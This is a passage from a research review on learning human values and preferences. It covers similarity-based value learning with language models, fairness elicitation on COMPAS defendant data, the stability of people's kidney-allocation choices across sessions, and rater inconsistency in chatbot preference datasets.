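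The researchers averaged the similarity ratings into a table covering all 1,225 pairs. They made similar tables from 20 language models and measured how closely each matched the human one. GPT-4's table matched best, with a correlation of only 0.40.

Each table then served as a kernel for a simple learning program, which predicted an action's value from the values of similar actions. The program chose from 25 of the actions and received a noisy version of the human rating after each choice. After 1,000 choices, it chose among the other 25 without feedback. A choice counted as bad if people had rated the action below 50.

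The table shows how the program's results correlated with the language model's agreement with human similarity judgments. If the hypothesis is right, the correlations should be positive for ratings and negative for bad choices.

| Value | Average rating, while learning | Bad choices, while learning | Average rating, new actions | Bad choices, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
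| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

More human-like similarity judgments were associated with better choices about new actions on nine of the ten values. Wynn and colleagues report no significant effect for the tenth, difficulty. They suspect that a shared sense of similarity doesn't capture how hard an action seems because that depends too much on each person's abilities.

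The evidence about mistakes during learning is weaker. For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, programs whose similarity judgments were more human-like made more bad choices. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad choices were only just below the cutoff of 50, while severely bad ones became much rarer. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the result depends on how one counts harm.

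The researchers report very small p-values for most of these correlations. They could get values this small from 20 language models only by counting each run as a separate observation, even though all 100 runs for a model used the same similarity table. The p-values therefore make the evidence look more certain than it is.

In a more direct test, Wynn and colleagues gradually moved each language model's similarity table towards the human one, and the program's results improved on every measure. This makes it less likely that some other difference between the models explains the correlations.

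### A control based on text length

Wynn and colleagues also checked whether human similarity judgments would help with learning anything, not just values. They made a second table in which actions were similar if their descriptions had similar lengths, and a second reward equal to the length of the description.

| Similarity table | Reward | Average reward, while learning | Average reward, new actions |
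|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 80 | 71 |
| Text length | Morality | 44 | 52 |
| Human | Text length | 70 | 48 |
| Text length | Text length | 80 | 44 |

With the human table, the program made 38 bad moral choices in 1,000 while learning, compared with 594 with the length table. The program learned length better with the length table, as expected, but did not do better with it on new descriptions. This last result depended heavily on which descriptions the researchers held out.

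Text length is a weak baseline, so the size of the gap on morality is weak evidence of how much better human similarity judgments are than a reasonable alternative. Human judgments also helped more with some values than others. On new actions, the program made about 3 bad choices per 1,000 for fairness but 410 per 1,000 for compassion.

In this study, using human similarity judgments did not save work. The similarity table required 28,000 ratings, while rating all 50 actions on all ten values took about 10,000. People had also compared the actions treated as new with the old ones, and asking them for value judgments instead would have been less work. Similarity judgments would save work if a system could learn from them and then compare actions that nobody had rated, as SIRL does for movements.

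Nine chatbots that Wynn and colleagues tested on the morality task already averaged fewer than three immoral choices per run, so the task was too easy to show how much such systems would benefit from better similarity judgments.

### Why new cases matter most

Wynn and colleagues also explain mathematically why errors about new cases are especially costly. Suppose a program has value judgments for two old cases, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Let $s$ be the similarity between the old cases, and let the new case have similarity $t$ to each of them. Identical cases have a similarity of 1. In this simplified example, the program predicts the new case's value as

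$$\hat{y} = \frac{t\,(y_1 + y_2)}{1 + s}.$$

The numerator carries the old verdicts over to the new case. The denominator prevents double counting, because two verdicts on nearly identical cases provide little more information than one.

Suppose people gave each old case a value of −30, with $s = 0.5$ and $t = 0.6$. The prediction is −24. If the program underestimates $t$ by 0.3, the prediction becomes −12, so a harmful action looks half as bad as it should. If it underestimates $s$ by 0.3 instead, the prediction becomes −30, which is off by only 6.

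The experimental results are consistent with this argument. For morality, the average rating of the program's choices among new actions correlated at 0.77 with how human-like the similarities between new and old actions were, but only at 0.50 with how human-like the similarities among old actions were. The first correlation was also higher than the second for every other value except difficulty.

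This is a problem for the method, because the most important similarities are the ones people are least likely to have judged. Language models can supply the missing judgments, but they can get new cases wrong. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models matched human moral judgments on 30 existing scenarios but did worse after small changes in wording. For example, given two nearly identical descriptions, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral.

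*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that the moral concepts inside one family of models did not detectably match a grouping from moral psychology. But that grouping comes from a theory, so ordinary people's similarity judgments might not match it either.

In more than 2,300 simulations, Wynn and colleagues corrupted the similarity table by replacing some of the moral scores behind it with random ones. With enough corruption, the program did worse than a standard method that learns about each action separately, without a table. The correct table in these simulations came directly from the actions' moral scores, so similar actions were always about equally good, which isn't guaranteed with real similarity judgments.

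### How training on one value affects others

Similarity between values, rather than between actions, might help predict the side effects of training. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They trained four open-weight language models on 49 of these values, one at a time, then used 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict to test how far each model followed the other values.

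Suppose a model chooses the honest option in 60% of the relevant scenarios, and in 80% after training on fairness. The training closed half of the gap to 100%, so the carry-over is $(0.8 - 0.6)/(1 - 0.6) = 0.5$.

The researchers then checked whether similarity between two values could predict this number before training. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted it, with a correlation of 0.05. The best method reached 0.45. For this method, the researchers ran the model on responses that follow a value and on responses that oppose it, and recorded the average difference in the model's internal activity. Two values count as similar if these differences point in similar directions. No symmetric measure could have exceeded about 0.89, because it gives each pair of values a single score, while training on fairness may affect honesty more than training on honesty affects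 fairness.

These similarities come from models rather than people. They were highly consistent across the models tested, with an average correlation of 0.84, but that doesn't show people would group the values in the same way. Liu and colleagues also compared how well different groupings of the values matched the observed carry-over. A grouping from a model's internal activity matched best, at 2.61 standard deviations better than random groupings, followed by categories based on theories of human values at 1.62 and groups based on written descriptions at 0.95. The theory-based categories therefore matched some of the pattern, but the study did not test human similarity judgments.

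The same measure helped predict how firmly a model would keep to several values at once. The researchers trained a model on 64 sets of six values, then inserted into its conversations a response that violated those values. Models trained on sets of more similar values were more likely to return to them (a correlation of 0.43). A developer could use such similarities to decide which side effects to test for, but a correlation of 0.45 is too weak to replace the tests.

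### Alike but valued differently

Two people can agree about which patients are alike and still disagree about who should get a kidney. In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) distinguish differences in judgment from differences in how people represent what they are judging, and argue that neither kind is necessary or sufficient for the other. For example, early astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe represented it differently from those who put the Sun there, but predicted much the same planetary positions. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that language models resembled people in how they judged the character of whistleblowers, but attributed different motives to them.

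SIRL allows for such disagreement because it learns a separate reward for each person on top of the shared map. Separating the map from the reward may also help explain why people disagree. If two people share a map but reach opposite verdicts, they probably weigh the same considerations differently. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents, and treats disagreement despite similar reasoning as the strongest sign of a conflict of values. If two people's maps differ, they may not be judging the same thing. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) goes further and argues that systems must align representations before values, though its argument is theoretical.

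People may not share a single map, however. Oktar and colleagues cite research suggesting that 10 to 30 versions of even simple concepts, such as common animals, exist in the population. A map averaged over everyone's answers could misrepresent many people.

The objection is more serious for systems that apply the verdict on one case directly to another. Suppose a program assigns the two prisoner campaigns a similarity of 0.9, and values typically vary by 40 points. The kind of statistical model that Wynn and colleagues analyse then predicts that the campaigns' values will differ by about $40\sqrt{2(1 - 0.9)}$, or 18 points. If people value one at 40 and the other at −40, the program's estimate for the second will be badly wrong until someone judges that campaign.

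Asking people how similar the campaigns are *morally* would avoid this error. But the raters would then have to apply their own values, and people with different values might answer differently. The data would no longer be a neutral basis for learning everybody's preferences. General similarity judgments are easier to share, but they predict verdicts less well and may lead a system to apply a verdict to the wrong cases. SIRL is closer to using general similarity, and Tian and colleagues' method is closer to using moral similarity.

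A system could also predict how much a person values something new from what it helps them achieve. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that we can be confident a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we have never seen them react to one. We infer this from the stranger's interest in staying healthy, not from the scorpion's resemblance to other things they dislike. Similarly, if a vaccine cuts someone's risk of flu from 30% to 10%, and avoiding flu is worth 50 points to them, the vaccine is worth 10 points.

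This approach could handle unprecedented events, which may not resemble anything people have judged before. But it requires knowing people's basic values and their beliefs about causes, and de Font-Reaulx offers no experiment showing that a machine could learn these reliably. Those beliefs can also be false. If someone values smoking only because they think it is harmless, a system that understood this would still have to decide whether to give them cigarettes.

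## Studies of people judging defendants and patients

Individual fairness requires a distance measure of how alike people are, and researchers have tried to learn one from people's judgments of criminal defendants. They use records that the news organisation ProPublica gathered on people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Courts across the United States use the COMPAS tool to predict whether such defendants will commit another crime, and judges use its scores to help decide on bail.

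### Ratings turned into a distance

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, used Prolific, a website for paid online studies, to recruit 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury. They kept the 20 who passed their attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. Each person read about the same 200 defendants and, for each one, judged how likely the defendant was to commit another crime within two years, said whether they would grant bail, and rated their confidence in the bail decision. Their predictions about reoffending were right 62.4% of the time, similar to participants' accuracy in two earlier studies.

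The researchers made triplets from the five-point ratings of risk, without asking anyone to compare defendants. A defendant rated 2 counted as more similar to one rated 3 than to one rated 5. They chose ratings because records of judgments about single cases are easier to find than records of comparisons. They used three existing methods to fit Mahalanobis distances to 140 of the defendants and tested these on the other 60. The baselines were straight-line distance and a standard formula that corrects for correlations between features without using human judgments.

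The learned distances violated clearly fewer triplets than either baseline, but were only slightly better at predicting a defendant's rating from the ratings of the five nearest defendants. In a further test, which used COMPAS's own scores instead of the human ratings, straight-line distance violated 31% to 40% of triplets, depending on how far apart the scores had to be, and the best learned distance violated 29% to 38%. The difference was only two to five percentage points, about as big as the reported margins of error, though Wang and colleagues call it a large margin.

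A distance learned from risk ratings also reflects only one way defendants can be alike. Two people with the same rating count as similar even if one is a teenager with a single serious offence and the other is fifty with many minor ones. The claims-only matrix for kidney patients had the same property. Raters also made different bail decisions at the same level of perceived risk. Among defendants they considered "likely" to reoffend, one rater granted bail to 95.6% and another to none. The payment scheme may have made the answers less informative about fairness, because participants earned ten cents for each bail decision that matched what the defendant later did and lost ten cents for each that didn't.

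### Pairs to treat alike, without a distance

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) ask stakeholders directly what fairness requires for pairs of people. A stakeholder can say that the system must treat the two the same, must treat a specified one at least as well as the other, or may treat them differently. The answers don't have to be consistent with any measure of distance between people. For example, someone can say that A and B must be treated the same, and B and C too, but that A and C may be treated differently.

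The algorithm then looks for the most accurate classifier that respects these answers, with two kinds of slack. If stakeholders say that person $j$ must do at least as well as person $i$, the requirement is

$$P(i \text{ gets the good outcome}) - P(j \text{ gets the good outcome}) \le \gamma + \alpha_{ij}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a gap that nobody counts as unfair, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is any excess beyond it. $\eta$ caps the average excess, an average that gives more weight to pairs that more stakeholders chose. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with Serena Williams, who was penalized for arguing with an umpire in the 2018 US Open final, and James Blake, who said he had done worse without being penalized. If umpires let Blake off 80% of the time and Williams 50%, the gap is 0.3. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, the excess is 0.2.

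The answers still affect one another. If $\gamma$ is zero, treating A like B and B like C means treating A like C, even though the stakeholder allowed A and C to be treated differently. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, A's and C's chances can differ by up to 0.2.

Without a distance, the system has no formula for whether a new pair should count as alike. Jung and colleagues prove that if a classifier comes from a sufficiently simple class and respects enough randomly chosen pairs, it will respect new random pairs almost as well on average. It can still severely violate the constraints for a few pairs.

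Jung and colleagues tried the method with 43 undergraduates. Each saw 50 random pairs of defendants and said whether the system should treat the two equally. The information shown included race, sex, age and criminal history, but not whether the person had reoffended. The researchers gave no guidance about fairness, so a student who thought police watched minorities too closely could discount minority defendants' criminal records. The students asked for equal treatment in 1,432 of the 2,150 pairs, an average of about 33 per student.

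The researchers then trained classifiers to satisfy each student separately. Without constraints, the best classifier was wrong 32% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some students' constraints were so demanding that the classifier could do little better than mix its best predictions with random guesses. For other students, a slight loss of accuracy removed most of the unfairness.

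The number of pairs a student chose explained only part of this variation. With $\gamma$ at 0.3, it had a correlation of 0.69 with the classifier's error. But the error still varied by nearly 8 percentage points among students who chose about 16 pairs each, so it also mattered a good deal which defendants a student wanted the system to treat alike. The number of pairs that matched a defendant who reoffended with one who didn't predicted the error less well, with a correlation of 0.49, even though a classifier should lose accuracy when it must treat two such defendants alike.

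Together, the panel's constraints reduced accuracy as much as those of the most demanding individual students. But when the algorithm could choose which constraints to violate, it regained its full accuracy with an average violation of about 25%. Jung and colleagues conclude that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. If so, developers could satisfy most of the panel's constraints with little loss of accuracy, but the algorithm would be choosing whose views to override based on accuracy. Those views could belong mostly to the same few students, and the average violation would not reveal this.

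The students had no personal stake in COMPAS, and Jung and colleagues warn against using the students' answers to set policy. Each student also judged a different random set of pairs, so some of the apparent differences between students may come from which defendants they saw.

### How large a gap people accept

Jung and colleagues varied $\gamma$ themselves, whereas Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asked people to set it. Ten annotators first judged whether a risk tool should treat the two people in each pair similarly, for 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.55 and 0.51 respectively, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. For each group, Shah fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the majority's answers, scaled so that "similar" and "not similar" are equally likely at a distance of 1.

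Thirty Black and thirty white respondents then each judged 200 pairs of defendants that the fitted distance treated as similar. They saw the risk score a model had given each defendant and said whether the gap between the two scores was acceptable. The typical Black respondent was as likely to accept as reject a gap of 3.9 percentage points. For the typical white respondent, that gap was 6.3 points. The statistical evidence for a difference between the groups was weak. Each group judged defendants of its own race, so any difference could come from the defendants instead of the respondents.

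Training with these limits cost little accuracy. When Shah trained a model to keep gaps below 10 points, 22% of similar pairs exceeded the respondents' limits. Training with the respondents' own limits reduced this to 3.4%, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. (Shah replaced two of the features for this test, so the distances no longer meant exactly what the annotators had expressed.)

Shah also tried moving every score nine-tenths of the way to 50%. This removed all the violations in the test. Accuracy didn't change, because each score stayed on the same side of 50%, but the scores became almost useless as estimates of risk. Their mean squared error rose from 0.211 to 0.244, close to the 0.25 that would result from giving every defendant a score of 50%. A low rate of violations is therefore poor evidence that a system treats people well unless the system also makes useful distinctions.

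Uncertainty about people's standard can also force larger changes to scores. Suppose five defendants have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and similar people's scores may differ by at most 0.05. If people want the first and second treated alike, and the third and fourth, moving each of these scores by 0.1 is enough. The same is true if they instead want the second and third treated alike, and the fourth and fifth. A developer who doesn't know which standard applies and tries to satisfy both must bring all five scores within 0.2 of each other, so the first and last must each move by 0.4. Shah proves that with $n$ people, this kind of caution can multiply the largest necessary change by as much as $n - 1$.

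Other researchers ask people about the goals themselves. *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes an interactive tool that Hsiao, Roth and colleagues developed to find out what people prefer when definitions of fairness conflict.

### Asking the same kidney question up to twenty times

These fairness studies treat people's answers as stable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption by repeatedly asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants, recruited through Prolific, judged 60 pairs of invented patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' sides to make these repeated pairs harder to recognise.

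In the first study, patients differed in life gained, child dependents, past drinking and past crimes. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, obesity and ability to work. Participants in the second study saw each repeated pair twice per session. The researchers analysed only people who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 of the 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of the 82 in the second.

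Response stability was the share of a repeated pair's presentations in which a person chose the patient they picked more often. Someone who picks the same patient in eight of ten presentations is 80% stable. The lowest possible value is 50%, because one of the two patients must get at least half the choices. The table gives three of the features for the repeated pairs in the second study.

| Pair | Years gained, A / B | Elderly dependents, A / B | Years waiting, A / B | Answers for A | Average stability |
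|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 20 / 5 | 2 / 0 | 5 / 3 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 20 / 10 | 1 / 0 | 5 / 5 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 7 | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Contested 1 | 25 / 20 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 7 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Contested 2 | 10 / 20 | 1 / 0 | 5 / 3 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Contested 3 | 5 / 10 | 0 / 2 | 7 / 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Only one pair in the first study divided people as much as these contested pairs, and stability on it was 89.7%. Stability varied widely between individuals. On each contested pair in the second study, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, while a few had a stability close to 50%. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

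For the second contested pair, the published averages imply that two answers from the same person differed about 20% of the time, compared with about 50% for two different people. The identity for repeated questions then gives a lasting disagreement of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the even split came more from differences between people than from wavering. If people remembered their earlier answers despite the shuffling, the true amount of wavering was higher.

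### Close calls, not haste

Rushing does not seem to explain why people changed their answers, because removing the quickest answers did not raise stability. Average stability in the second study was 93.1% for all the repeated pairs and 92.1% for answers that took at least nine seconds. On the contested pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On the second contested pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Mistaken clicks are also an unlikely explanation, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs.

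The number of differing features didn't explain much either. The first easy pair differed in all five features, as the contested pairs did, but people's answers to it were 99% stable.

Boerstler and colleagues found better evidence that people waver when a decision is close. They used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each person's weights and then calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. On contested pairs, responses were more stable when the gap was larger, with a correlation of 0.43. The model predicts this pattern even if a person's noise never changes. Such a person would choose the higher-scoring patient 99% of the time if the gap were 4.6, and 86% of the time if it were 1.8.

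But the test is partly circular, because the researchers estimated the weights from data that included the repeated pairs. If someone alternates between two patients when a pair is repeated, the model will tend to give those patients similar scores. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, avoids this problem by estimating each person's weights only from pairs that appeared once. It still found that people were less stable on pairs whose patients had similar scores under these weights.

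This makes the weights harder to learn, because the close pairs that reveal the most about how a person trades one consideration against another also get the least reliable answers. Easy pairs reveal little, since almost any sensible weights predict the same choice.

Boerstler and colleagues point out that some wavering on close pairs may reflect indifference. The patients will still care about the outcome, so a system that learned from an indifferent person would need an acceptable way to break ties.

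### Comparing one person's sessions

Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether the way people decided changed between sessions. They trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session, then used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients (6,561 pairs in the first study and 5.76 million in the second). They then counted how often the same person's models from two sessions predicted the same choice.

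Even a perfectly consistent participant would not score 100%, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. The researchers therefore invented a decision-maker that always followed a fixed rule. In the second study, it chose whoever had waited longer, then broke ties by elderly dependents, years gained, obesity and working hours, in that order. They applied this rule to the same pairs that each participant had seen and trained models on the resulting answers.

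They used logistic regression, which estimates weights like those in the kidney example, and a random forest. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, so it can also learn rules such as "dependents matter only if the patient has waited a long time".

| Models compared | Study 1, random forest | Study 1, weights | Study 2, random forest | Study 2, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 90.3% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
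| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 84.8% | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 79.9% | 73.4% | 77.7% |

Random forests fitted to different sessions from the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, compared with about 88% for the consistent rule. Boerstler and colleagues take this gap as evidence that people change how they decide. But a person with fixed weights who sometimes wavers would also show less agreement than the rule, because each session would contain different stray answers and the models would fit some of them. A better baseline would be a simulated person with fixed weights who wavers as often as real participants do. If the participants' models agreed less than the simulated person's, the participants' weights had probably changed.

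Models of different people agreed with each other almost as often as models of the same person did, which Boerstler and colleagues found surprising. But the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, or up to 600 answers, while the models of the same person used one session each. More data makes a model less erratic, so the gap would probably have been wider if every model had used a single session.

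### Do people drift or scatter?

A person who changes their mind once can have the same stability as one who wavers throughout. Suppose two people each see a pair ten times. One chooses A five times and then B five times, while the other alternates. Both are 50% stable, but only the first seems to have adopted a new view.

Keswani and colleagues' larger study gives some evidence on this because it tracks change over time. It ran up to five sessions, up to three days apart, and described patients by eight features. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6% to 20% of the time.

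The researchers trained a model on each session, as Boerstler and colleagues had done, and corrected for chance agreement. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. If participants had only wavered randomly around fixed weights, sessions a day apart would have differed as much as sessions two weeks apart. For participants who were unstable by both measures, models trained on their answers also became less accurate over time.

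Some people took fewer features into account in later sessions, while others seemed to vary at random. Using fewer features could mean that a person had worked out what mattered to them, or that they were tired of answering 60 questions at a time and had found a shortcut. A developer might want to respect the first kind of change and ignore the second, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

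### Reasoning aloud about patients

Interviews can show some of the reasons behind such changes. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans recruited through Prolific. Participants imagined helping a hospital committee write its rules for allocating kidneys. They first said which features should matter, then explained their choice of patient in each of three pairs. Two of the pairs came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, and the interviewees split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

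While reasoning, four of the 20 people changed their view of which features mattered. Two changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't count, but during a comparison began to use it as a sign of quality of life. Six people said they were unsure of their judgments, and some of them thought more information might change their choice.

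Ten people used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot represent. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that whether one child or two might lose a parent, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Others ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years. The interviewer had told them that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

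When the researchers described several ways of deciding, many participants said that giving each feature a weight was closest to what they did. But they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. One participant reported giving waiting time more weight in one comparison than in another because the patients in the first were otherwise more alike. The weight may have changed, but even with fixed weights, waiting time is more likely to decide the choice when the other differences are small.

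If a person's rule has a threshold, the weights fitted to their choices can change between sessions even when the rule stays the same. Suppose a person gives a patient 0.1 points for each year of life gained and 0.5 points for having any dependents. If one session compares patients with no dependents to patients with one, an analyst who fits a weighted sum will conclude that each dependent is worth 0.5 points. The estimate will be 0.25 if the next session compares no dependents to two, and zero if it compares one to three. In the kidney studies, most pairs were random, so each session contained a somewhat different mix of comparisons.

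In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) try to learn these rules from each person's choices. Their model first edits each feature, for example by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some", ignoring working hours, or making each extra year of life count for less than the last. It then combines the edited features with a fixed rule such as Bradley–Terry. How it edits one feature can depend on another, so dependents might count only when the patient is young.

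Cousins and colleagues report that these models predict people's choices about kidneys at least as well as earlier models do, and that people can read the rules in them. This makes the models easier to check, since a participant could read the rule and say whether they use it. Good predictions alone do not show that people follow the rule, because different ways of thinking can lead to the same choices.

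### Noise, or values formed while answering?

The people in these studies may have fixed weights, with answers that vary randomly around those weights. They may instead work out what matters to them as they answer, in which case there may be no settled weights for the analyst to find.

The contrast between easy and contested pairs fits the first reading well but doesn't rule out the second. Someone who has never thought about kidney allocation can see that a patient who would gain more years, has waited longer and supports more dependents should come first. They have to work out their values only when these considerations conflict. The slower answers on contested pairs are just as ambiguous, because people might take longer either to detect a small difference or to decide what they think.

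Change over time is harder to explain as noise. The difference between sessions grew in the larger study, and some people tended to use fewer features, which suggests that at least some participants changed how they decided. The interviews provide more direct evidence, because people gave reasons for revising their views. But the interviewers' questions may have caused some of these revisions, and a single conversation can't show whether a new view lasted.

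The two readings probably apply to different people and to different questions. Many participants gave the same answer to a contested pair every time, which would be surprising if they were inventing new values each session. For them, fitted weights may be a reasonable summary. A smaller group seems to have been forming or simplifying their views during the study. The size of that group is unclear because the differences between sessions combine real change with noise and the errors of models trained on 60 answers.

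If a person's answers scatter around fixed weights, an AI developer can get a better estimate of those weights by asking again and averaging. Averaging can mislead if the weights themselves change. Suppose someone gives each dependent a weight of 0.5 in the first week and, after thinking about fairness to people without children, a weight of zero in the second. The average would be 0.25, a weight this person never held. *Moral Change or Noise?* asks whether a system should follow the earlier view, the later one, or neither, and concludes that the answer depends on whether the person has adopted new values or changed for some arbitrary reason.

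Researchers could test these interpretations more directly by comparing repeats within a session with repeats a week or more apart. Both kidney studies collected such repeats. Apart from the effects of memory, noise around fixed weights should produce the same rate of reversals at any interval, while lasting changes of view should make reversals more common as the interval grows. Researchers could also show people their own reversals and ask which answer they stand by.

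The interviewers suggest letting people discuss their reasons before a system learns from their choices. Discussion might produce views that people would continue to hold, but it would also give whoever leads it some influence over the result.

All participants in the kidney studies were online volunteers judging invented patients, and many recruits to the repeated studies dropped out or answered too few questions to be included. Those who remained may have been more careful than most people, or more interested in the subject. Boerstler and colleagues expect that doctors or kidney patients might waver by different amounts and for different reasons. A transplant doctor who has had to defend such decisions for years may have firmer weights than someone considering the question for the first time, but none of these studies tested this.

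## Evidence from preference data for language models

Chatbot developers collect far more comparisons than the kidney studies did, but they seldom ask anyone the same question twice. A rater typically reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better reply. A reward model scores both replies, and training adjusts it to reduce the penalty

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

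This is the Bradley–Terry model again. If the chosen reply scores 1.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the model assigns the rater's choice a 62% chance, and the penalty is 0.47. If the scores were reversed, the penalty would be 0.97.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that when several raters judge the same pair, developers usually keep only the majority's choice. A three-to-one split among four raters then counts the same as a unanimous choice.

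Developers also tend to pair replies at random, which wastes comparisons. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) ran simulations with 100 items and chose informative pairs instead. Random pairing needed more than 17,500 comparisons to do better than their method did with fewer than 2,500. But every simulated item had a true score, and real raters may not have settled opinions.

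### Three scores for the same greeting

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked how consistent raters were in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The audit therefore covers ratings rather than pairwise preferences, which can stay the same when ratings change. For example, a person can rate a reply 50 the first time and 80 the second, but prefer it to a ruder reply both times.

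The researchers used software that compares the meanings of sentences to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ratings by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 20% | 36% |
| Inconsistent pairs for the median rater | 56% | 37% |

The two PRISM percentages are compatible only if the more consistent raters supplied most of the pairs. The PluriHarms figures come from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful, so some difference was appropriate. On the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan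 to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistencies involved exactly the same prompt, reply and chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four categories.

| Category | What lies behind the answer | Share of the 44 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | 57% | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
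| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot, based on whatever stands out | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | 9% | A reply that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real view that hasn't settled yet | 2% | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

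The 44 cases include only ratings that changed by at least 15 points, so these percentages don't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers also used the type of content to sort the cases, so their finding that every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude is partly circular. And a reply can deserve different ratings in different conversations. One person rated a reply made up of "You're welcome!" and a friendly remark 100 the first time and 50 the second, but the earlier advice may have been worse the second time.

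### Inconsistent raters were more lenient

If inconsistency were only random error, consistent and inconsistent raters should give about the same average rating. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

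The new verdicts were not necessarily better. Part of the difference could come from the ends of the scale, because someone who rates every prompt above 90 can never be inconsistent by 15 points, while someone who rates prompts around 60 can. Some verdicts would also flip if the researchers removed the same number of raters at random. If lenient raters have real but less settled views, removing them changes whose values the system learns. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. Developers also could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

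Defenders of current practice can reply that unstable answers still carry information. A person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can reasonably learn it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but object that the same statistical model would also find a "preference" in the answers of someone who has none, or whose answers follow the wording of the question. With the reactor prompts, for example, if raters respond to particular technical phrases, a reward model could learn to penalise the phrases instead of the danger.

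### Comparing the same replies again

*Position* leaves open how stable comparisons are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small direct test. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They could also answer "about the same", so some of the other 32% may be changes to or from a tie rather than reversals. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

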